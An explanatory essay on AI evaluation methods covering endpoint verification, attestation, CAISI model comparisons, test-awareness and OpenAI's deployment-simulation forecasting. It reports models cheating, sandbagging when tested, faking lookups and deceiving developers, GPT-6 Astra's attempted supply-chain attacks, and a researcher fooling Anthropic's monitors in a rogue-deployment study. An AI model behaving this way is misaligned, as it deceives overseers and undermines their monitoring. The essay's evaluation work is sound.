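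*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual odd answers instead of an overall shift, because an honest host can shift all the answers through its choice of randomness, repetition penalties or default system prompt. A substitute model produces some answers that are unlikely for the claimed model at any randomness setting. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from real endpoints, including 26 honest ones that served two open models. They report that other methods, when adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, had no power to detect a host that sent 10% of 200 requests to a substitute. But API-TAIL has to calculate how likely the claimed model is to give each answer, and an outsider can do that only with the model's weights.

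For closed models, hidden reasoning makes auditing even harder. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking a model's identity from the reasoning summaries that users see. Its premise is that outsiders usually can't see a provider's logs or control how it samples answers, and that tests based on style or behaviour are unreliable for detecting a realistic swap of one model for another.

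### What attestation would add

All these methods infer the system from its answers. With attestation, the provider would instead supply evidence of what it ran. In the simplest form, a signed statement, the developer hashes the model's weights, attaches the hash to each response and signs both with a private key. An evaluator could then check, without seeing the weights, whether the public endpoint reports the same hash as the pre-release one. The signature would make it hard for the developer to deny having made the claim, but it would not prove the claim true, since a misconfigured server could attach the wrong hash.

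Hardware-backed attestation reduces the need to trust the developer. Some processors can measure the software and data loaded into a protected part of memory and sign the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. If every response carried a signed measurement, a provider could not secretly send one request in ten to a cheaper model, but the evaluator would have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

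In theory, a provider could also prove mathematically that it had run a particular model on a particular input. In 2024, Gao and colleagues considered this impractical for large language models, noting that a proof for a single prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes to generate.

Attestation covers only the parts of the system that the chip measures. If the filters, router and system prompt run on other machines, they could change while the hash of the weights stayed the same. A different hash also doesn't show how large a change was, because altering a single bit of the weights would change the hash. Approved systems can also be faulty. Anthropic's compiler bug was in software that the company had deliberately deployed, so attested servers would have signed the bad answers too.

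## How far does a test result carry over to the product in use?

Even if an evaluator had signed proof of which weights, filters and prompts answered its requests, its score would describe only the tasks in the test. Readers want to know what happens when other people use the product for other purposes, and they usually conclude from the score that the product is safe, dangerous or better than a rival.

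The claim that a product is safe needs the most assumptions. The tasks have to cover the ways the product could do harm, the evaluator has to try as hard as a real attacker would, and the model has to behave in the test as it does in use. The claim that a product beats a rival requires that the two configurations match, or at least that their differences don't favour one side, and that the benchmark resembles the buyer's work.

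A finding that a model is dangerous carries over with fewer assumptions, because a single success shows that the weights can do the task. The reader still has to assume that real targets resemble the test's target and that people outside the laboratory can get the same help. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test of a new model from Moonshot AI. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in the simulated network attack, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it a way in, but they did not extend that conclusion to well-defended companies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models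 by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block this kind of work and that Moonshot was about to publish the weights, so outsiders could soon get the same help without going through Moonshot.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI has compared Chinese models with American ones since September 2025. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes the first round, which compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

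CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro by running the public weights on rented cloud GPUs with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It doesn't say how it reached the American models, but it presumably used their developers' endpoints, since their weights are closed.

| Part of the configuration | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | CAISI's cloud GPUs | Presumably the developers' own | No |
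| Scaffold for agent tasks | ReAct, from the Inspect software | The same | Yes |
| Token budget | 500,000 or 1 million per task, by CAISI's weighted count | The same | Yes |
| Reasoning setting | "max" | "max" for Opus 4.6, "xhigh" for the GPT models | Roughly |
| System prompt | As DeepSeek recommends | Not stated | Unknown |
| Filters outside the model | Probably none | Not stated | Unknown |

CAISI combined the scores with a method from school testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

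*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI scores capability on a scale where 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini (749) is within the margin of error. CAISI rated V4 as capable as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

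DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with CAISI's results. V4 came within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but it was far behind on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 79%), CAISI's own software test PortBench (44% against 78%) and a set of hard hacking challenges (32% against 71%). CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance, so it did not choose them because V4 did badly on them. The puzzles and PortBench are not public, so V4 is unlikely to have trained on them.

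That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but outsiders can't rerun PortBench. CAISI gave each of five subject areas equal weight, and for V4 the hacking and puzzle areas contained one benchmark each, so two tests carried 40% of the weight. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The eight-month lag summarizes that suite reasonably well, but it is a poor guide for a customer who wants help with mathematics.

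CAISI served the model itself, so it risked the faults that other hosts of open models have run into. As a check, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. Those questions need no tools, so the check would not reveal a fault in tool calls like the one Moonshot found on several Kimi hosts.

The results for Kimi K2 Thinking show why this matters. CAISI scored it above Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, and below Opus 4 on all three tests that involve running commands:

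| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 66.7 |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 56.2 | 66.7 |

K2 Thinking may simply be a weak agent, but a host that garbled its tool calls would produce the same pattern. CAISI ran its test in the month when Moonshot found two hosts getting only 87% of tool calls right. There is no evidence that CAISI's copy had this fault, but Moonshot's tool-call check would have been an easy way to rule it out.

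A larger token budget could also have widened the American lead. CAISI allowed up to 1 million tokens per task, but AISI has seen models still improving at 50 million on similar hacking tasks, with newer models often gaining more. If the developers' filters blocked any of the hacking tasks, that would also have lowered the American scores. The known mismatches therefore probably led CAISI to understate the American lead in capability.

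On safeguards, the mismatch works the other way. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that, in jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests and the American models with 8%. If CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without filters and reached the American models through endpoints that had them, the 8% reflects the filters as well as the training. The comparison would be fair for someone choosing between downloading DeepSeek and buying an American product, but not for judging how well the companies train their models to refuse. It also would not describe a DeepSeek service whose host had added a filter.

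Results can also depend on the language of the question. In CAISI's tests, K2 Thinking endorsed Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. An English-only test would have missed most of this behavior, though it affects customers who write in Chinese.

The political setting is another reason for care. CAISI did the 2025 evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". A reader could reasonably worry that an agency with that brief would publish only results that suit it. The V4 report is some evidence against this. It found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had emphasised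 an American model that was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

Anzen Research reported that Kimi K3's rates of misaligned and persuasive behaviour also differed several-fold between two configurations, and that some of the model's refusal and knowledge scores reflected the host's filters as well as the model itself. The group is small and little known, but it publishes its logs, so anyone can check its work.

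### Models that recognise a test

Even when the test and the product use the same configuration, a model that suspects it is being tested may act differently, as o3 did in Apollo's experiment and as Astra may have done in AISI's simulation. How often models have reason to suspect a test depends on how different tests look from ordinary use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from a real user. They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit suspicion that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about the people or software overseeing it.

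| Source of the transcripts | Copy identified a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning included metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The copies mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. On SWE-bench, the copies identified every transcript as a test, but there was no mention of an alignment test in the reasoning.

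An invented example shows why suspicion that a model doesn't write down is the harder problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks a user is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 27% of samples and writes this down each time, the evaluator measures about 3.9% (0.27 × 1% + 0.73 × 5%), not far below the 5% rate with real users. If it suspects a test every time but writes this down in only 27% of samples, the evaluator measures 1%. In both cases 27% of the reasoning traces mention the suspicion, so the evaluator can't tell the cases apart by reading them.

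In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI cautioned that Sol might be less aware of tests or might be aware and not reveal it. Sol cheated openly in METR's tests, which suggests that it doesn't carefully hide its intentions, but a model could be careless in coding tasks and careful in honesty tests.

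### Replaying real conversations

A tester can avoid many of these signs by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method for this in June. OpenAI calls it Deployment Simulation:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model, after removing identifying details. Keep the conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
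2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies with automated tools for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They measured each forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

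They compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7 of 13. With only 13 cases, the method's true accuracy could be as low as 64% (at 95% confidence). For GPT-5.4, it came closer than a much simpler forecast, that nothing would change, in 11 of 20 categories, but its average accuracy was no better. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was already a good prediction. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method came closer in 8.

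OpenAI's largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which removes any error from using old conversations. Much of the error remained, because the software that generated the replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even when OpenAI tested its own model, differences between the test setup and the product caused more error than out-of-date conversations did.

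The forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The researchers left out Enterprise customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI learn from their data. This part of the study also excluded API and Codex traffic, so the rates may not apply to the customers of a company that builds on the API.

Simulations can also miss rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one (1 − e^−0.1 ≈ 0.095). Attackers are rare too, and a new model may attract uses that never appear in conversations with the old one. The researchers recommend using the method alongside tests that deliberately look for extreme cases.

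Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. OpenAI tried replaying about 120,000 Codex sessions from its own employees, using another model to imitate the output of each command. It gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past commands and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time before these additions and 49.5% after them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

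OpenAI has since applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reports that in about 0.25% of employees' coding tasks, the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, a team that gave it 2,000 such tasks a week would see about five such cases. The team could not estimate this number from METR's time horizon for the same model.

### What outsiders can replay

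Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's logs, so OpenAI asked in a companion post whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to share their chats. The researchers had reason to expect this to fail, since people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and the ways people use these models changed after the chats were collected.

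Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three models and compared the results with ChatGPT's real rates after release.

| Data and access | Average error |
|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT conversations, all categories | 1.75 times |
| WildChat, all categories | 2.44 times |
| WildChat, misalignment only, with the raw reasoning | 2.5 times |
| WildChat, misalignment only, without it | 3.1 times |

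If a forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of 2.44, the real rate is about 8 or 49. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones. It is less useful for choosing between models, since forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The average error was larger when the grader could not see the raw reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant, so outsiders may lose less by not seeing it in these chats than in tests for scheming.

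OpenAI's own researchers ran the study with graders that OpenAI had already validated, so it shows only what outsiders could do in principle. An evaluator using the public API would not have ChatGPT's system prompt, and would probably face a larger version of the software mismatch that caused OpenAI's worst errors. Evaluators would also need a large sample, because at the forecast rate for calculator hacking, 100,000 conversations would produce about two cases.

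WildChat may also be a better predictor for OpenAI's models than for others, since its conversations came from ChatGPT users. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility and ask other companies to check how well public data predicts their own models' behaviour. Anthropic or Google could publish the prediction error for each category without releasing any conversations.

### Use inside the company

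ChatGPT logs don't cover the agents that developers run for their own work, often on models that customers can't access. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 therefore studied the companies themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and non-public information about how staff used and monitored those models.

METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence:

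| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, the companies' accounts of internal use | They finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check; they were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
| Motive: would they try? | Incidents from public reports, the companies and METR's own tests | They routinely overstepped or deceived to finish hard tasks; METR knew of no agent taking egregious steps towards long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
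| Opportunity: could they succeed? | Details of monitoring, and an attack on Anthropic's monitors by a METR researcher working inside the company | The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost at once |

METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026, but could not have made it withstand a determined effort by the company to shut it down. Very little of the evidence for this conclusion could have come from a public endpoint. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and relied more on incidents in real work, which avoids part of the problem of models recognising tests.

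The conclusion depends on companies being willing to share unflattering facts. METR let companies withdraw silently until they approved the use of their information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with them influenced these choices. In return, no company had the right to approve the final report, though some had that right in earlier evaluations.

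METR's second exercise was narrower, examining only how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and was separate from the embedded evaluations that began that autumn. METR published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

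METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty.

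The speed-up estimate depended partly on models that outsiders could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes three unreleased models, trained between July and October, that METR saw under code names. The system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and adding the unreleased models raised it to 1.9. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

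METR acknowledged that some of the evidence was weak. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people answered with little thought and individual speed-ups don't translate directly into company-wide ones. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger.

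Outsiders can check even less of this report than of the first, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks METR worries about. His argument is reasonable to some extent for the technical details, but it also suits a company preparing to sell shares, and the public can't tell why Anthropic made each cut without seeing the evidence.

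METR was at least free to publish conclusions that Anthropic might not have chosen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood under its safety policy.

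## What must a report state for its score to be understood?

Most of the information a reader needs to interpret a score is far less sensitive than the findings Anthropic cut from METR's report. It includes which weights produced the answers, which filters were on and how many tokens each attempt could use. Several published norms call for reporting some of these facts, but none has become standard for outside evaluations.

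### What the published norms ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing a system card, and outsiders can use it to grade the finished card. Its elicitation criteria cover much of the tested configuration, including the model version and its relation to the launched version, which safeguards were active and how the testers got round them, and what the testers did to bring out the model's best performance. The first version applies only to benchmarks in chemistry and biology, so an evaluator reporting on a cyber range would have to adapt it.

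*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details missing from the other two, but all three were weak on example test questions and on a detailed list of elicitation conditions. The developers wrote these cards before STREAM existed, and three cards are a small sample. Still, the lack of a detailed list of elicitation conditions is a serious gap, because a reader would look there for the effort setting and the token budget.

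A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice reports mainly to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, on each model that could pose systemic risk. The report describes the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five transcripts of an agent at work would show much of the scaffold and the instructions, even if the company never described them. The company publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

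The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes what its member companies do and does not set requirements. The Forum writes that an outsider replicating a developer's test may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics, and that this is often difficult to achieve. It also notes that small changes in a prompt or in the randomness of the answers can alter a result, which is a good reason to record both.

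| Norm | Which model | Which protections | How hard the tester tried | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Version tested and its relation to the launched one | Safeguards active or bypassed | Elicitation methods | Readers of the system card |
| EU Code | Versions on offer | Differences in safeguards between versions | Samples from each relevant evaluation | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
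| Frontier Model Forum | A near-identical version, for replication | Separate assessments of capabilities and mitigations | Prompts and scoring rubrics, for replication | The outside assessor |
| Bowen and colleagues | Versions before and after mitigation | Results for both versions | Standardised methods | Approved government bodies; the public gets a minimum |

STREAM and the Code both date from the summer of 2025, before Anthropic began passing blocked requests to older models. An evaluator who follows either one should also report the fallback model and the share of requests it answered.

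### Results with and without safeguards

The last row of the table comes from *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper by Dillon Bowen and three colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. They reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely evaluated models both before and after mitigation, that methods were not standardised and that results were often too vague to guide policy. They recommend requiring companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies and setting minimum requirements for what companies tell the public.

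They argue that a single score is not enough. A low score from the released model doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or, like gpt-oss, has it but refuses to share it. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights. A high score from a model tested without safeguards doesn't show how well the released product protects the public.

Two scores settle both questions only if the tests are otherwise identical. Suppose a model scores 70% without safeguards and 10% with them, and the developer credits the safeguards with the 60-point difference. If the first test allowed ten attempts at maximum effort and the second allowed one at the default, part of the gap comes from the difference in attempts and effort. If the model without safeguards would have scored 40% with one attempt at the default effort, the safeguards account for only 30 points. Reporting the rest of the configuration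 therefore matters more when both results are published.

Neither number measures how well the safeguards hold up against a disguised request. To judge that, a reader needs the result of a safeguard test and the time and budget the attackers had.

### Three reports against one checklist

The table uses the nine entries of the tested configuration as a checklist for METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, Help Net Security's account of AISI's supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's one-sentence summary of outside testing of Claude Opus 5.5. The second column uses the press account because many people learn about AISI's results from the press. AISI's own report may state more. Anthropic's sentence, from the executive summary of its system card, is "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

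| Item | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Press account of AISI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's sentence on Opus 5.5 | What a reader can't tell if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Pre-release, no label | Not stated | Whether the released model would score the same |
| Variant | "Railfree" version also supplied | Not stated | Not stated | Whether refusals lowered the score |
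| System prompt | Not stated | Scope instructions described | Not stated | Whether the wording encouraged rule-breaking |
| Filters | Implied by "railfree" | Cyber classifiers off | Not stated | Whether the score describes the model or the product |
| Routing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Whether one model gave every answer |
| Effort | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Whether more reasoning would have helped |
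| Scaffold | ReAct; Codex setup guide supplied | Automated replies to the model's questions | Not stated | Whether another tester's score is comparable |
| Budget | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Whether the model failed or ran out of tokens |
| Scoring rule | Three rules, each with a result | Share of runs with a completed attack | Not stated | What counted as a success |

METR (2026) was most open about scoring, which needed the most explanation. Readers can see how much the time horizon changes under different rules for treating cheating, and can choose the rule that suits their question. But METR received two versions of the model and did not say which one produced the figures. The version may matter little on ordinary software tasks, because models seldom refuse them. The effort setting and the token budget probably matter more. METR explains its usual method in a separate paper,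 so one sentence saying that it had used its standard settings would have been enough.

The press account of the Astra test gives a rate of 29.2% without the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. A report also needs to explain its scoring rule. Help Net Security quotes AISI describing other things the model did, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Counting any unsanctioned activity would have given a higher rate than counting only completed attacks in the same transcripts.

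#### Five hours or fifteen

Coverage of AISI's December test on the Zero Energy network shows why a report should state which run its time and cost figures describe. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes, using $50 worth of tokens. Help Net Security gave the median run as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. Both can be right if TRT Haber's figures describe the fastest run. A company that took $50 as typical would underestimate an attacker's cost by a factor of more than three. For GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429.

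The same test shows that the nine entries omit the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved all the company's vulnerability research challenges but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network on every run it completed. These findings may conflict, or the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened".

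AISI describes its network in enough detail to make the second explanation plausible. It had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly inside the simulation. The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud identity service, which most organisations now rely on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Without a similar description of Irregular's targets, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the targets, the budget or the checkpoint.

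Task sets also change between tests. Sato explained that METR updates its task set by adding newer tasks, clarifying instructions and fixing bugs. METR retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated set so that every point on the chart came from the same version of the tasks. A reader who finds two scores for one model therefore needs to know the test version as well as the model version.

Another missing fact is whether the developer built a test before or after it trained the model, since a model may do better on situations that resemble its training. OpenAI added this to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, specifying which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face attack. It also expanded its account of the tests' limitations. OpenAI recorded the changes in a dated log at the top of the card, so anyone who had quoted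 the first version could see them.

#### What "consistent with" means

Anthropic's sentence in the table gives little detail, but the same system card contains METR's own, much more informative summary. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days, half of what the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

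METR also wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed the model's alignment. The executive summary omits both limits. It describes METR's findings as consistent with the "determination" that the model remains far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that METR had confirmed Anthropic was below the threshold.

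A finding can be consistent with a claim and still barely support it. Suppose a short evaluation would agree with Anthropic's claim 95% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. A reader who began with even odds should then raise the claim's probability to only 61% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)). METR does not give such rates, so a reader can't calculate the actual probability, but ten days and five tasks were unlikely to settle a question about a whole company's speed.

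Anthropic used nearly the same sentence about METR's testing for Fable 5.1 and, before that, for Fable 5. METR's eleven-week study then put the speed-up at about two times. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card had already put it at 1.5 times or more. METR's study also covered unreleased models, so it does not show that the September findings were wrong. But it suggests that a number with a margin of error would have prepared readers better than the word "consistent".

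Launch announcements can be more selective than system cards. Gooding's article for the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports Astra's perfect score on the ExploitBench benchmark alongside independent tests that found scope violations and gaps in monitoring. The benchmark and the independent tests measure different things, so a reader who sees only the benchmark score learns nothing about those problems.

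### What could harm someone if published

Developers and evaluators have good reasons to withhold some of this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people bypass them, and that full replication may require techniques a company considers proprietary. If an evaluator publishes all its questions, later models can be trained on them. METR itself thinks it is very reasonable for a developer to check a report for technical secrets before publication.

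These reasons apply to some entries of the checklist much more than to others. Tester B from the invented example, who got 16 successes in 20 attempts, could fill it in like this:

| Item | Tester B's statement | Harm in publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Pre-release, saved on 3 May; the released weights are later | Little after launch |
| Variant | Normal refusal training | Little |
| System prompt | Full text | Some, if it reveals how the product handles dangerous requests |
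| Filters | All off | Little, unless the statement includes detection thresholds |
| Routing | One model, no fallback | Little |
| Effort | Maximum | Little |
| Scaffold | Tester's own, condenses old material; code on request | Considerable, if the tester has tuned it for attacks |
| Budget | 20 million tokens per attempt, 20 attempts | Little |
| Scoring rule | Reading the secret file counts as success; nothing excluded | Little |

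Seven of the nine lines would be of almost no use to an attacker or a competitor. The developers' decisions support this. OpenAI's communications and legal teams approved a post that named the final checkpoint and the railfree version, and Anthropic accepted a text that gave the number of days and tasks. Confidentiality is therefore a weak explanation for a missing token budget. Habit and lack of space are more likely, and a standard table would address both.

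For the remaining lines, an evaluator can say that it has withheld something. A reader who sees "Scaffold: withheld because it automates attacks" knows not to compare the score with another tester's. If the report omits the line, the reader can't tell whether the tester used an unusual scaffold or forgot to mention an ordinary one.

### Confidential versions and outside readers

Details withheld from publication can still go to someone able to judge them. The EU Code and Bowen and colleagues both name public authorities as the recipients. Sending the details there keeps working exploits off the internet, but it helps the public only if the authority has the staff to read the reports and is willing to object.

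An independent evaluator can also read the unredacted report and assess the redactions. Anthropic gave METR its full report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. METR also tried to mark each place where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so that readers could see which parts of the argument they could not check themselves.

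METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a different Anthropic report. That report relied heavily on evidence that had never been public, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. This was a bigger difficulty than redactions, and Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Even with this confidential access, METR published its criticism, with the original and updated reviews together and an appendix on the differences between them.

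This arrangement reached its limit with METR's later report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Readers knew that Anthropic had cut key evidence but could not weigh it themselves, so they had to rely heavily on one non-profit, METR, for a disputed judgement about a whole company.

Single scores are easier to examine, because evaluators can often release transcripts with the dangerous parts removed. A transcript shows what the scaffold sent, when a filter intervened and why an attempt ended. Long agent runs produce more text than most people will read, but AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Publishing even a few transcripts from each test would let outsiders fill in several lines of the checklist without asking the evaluator.
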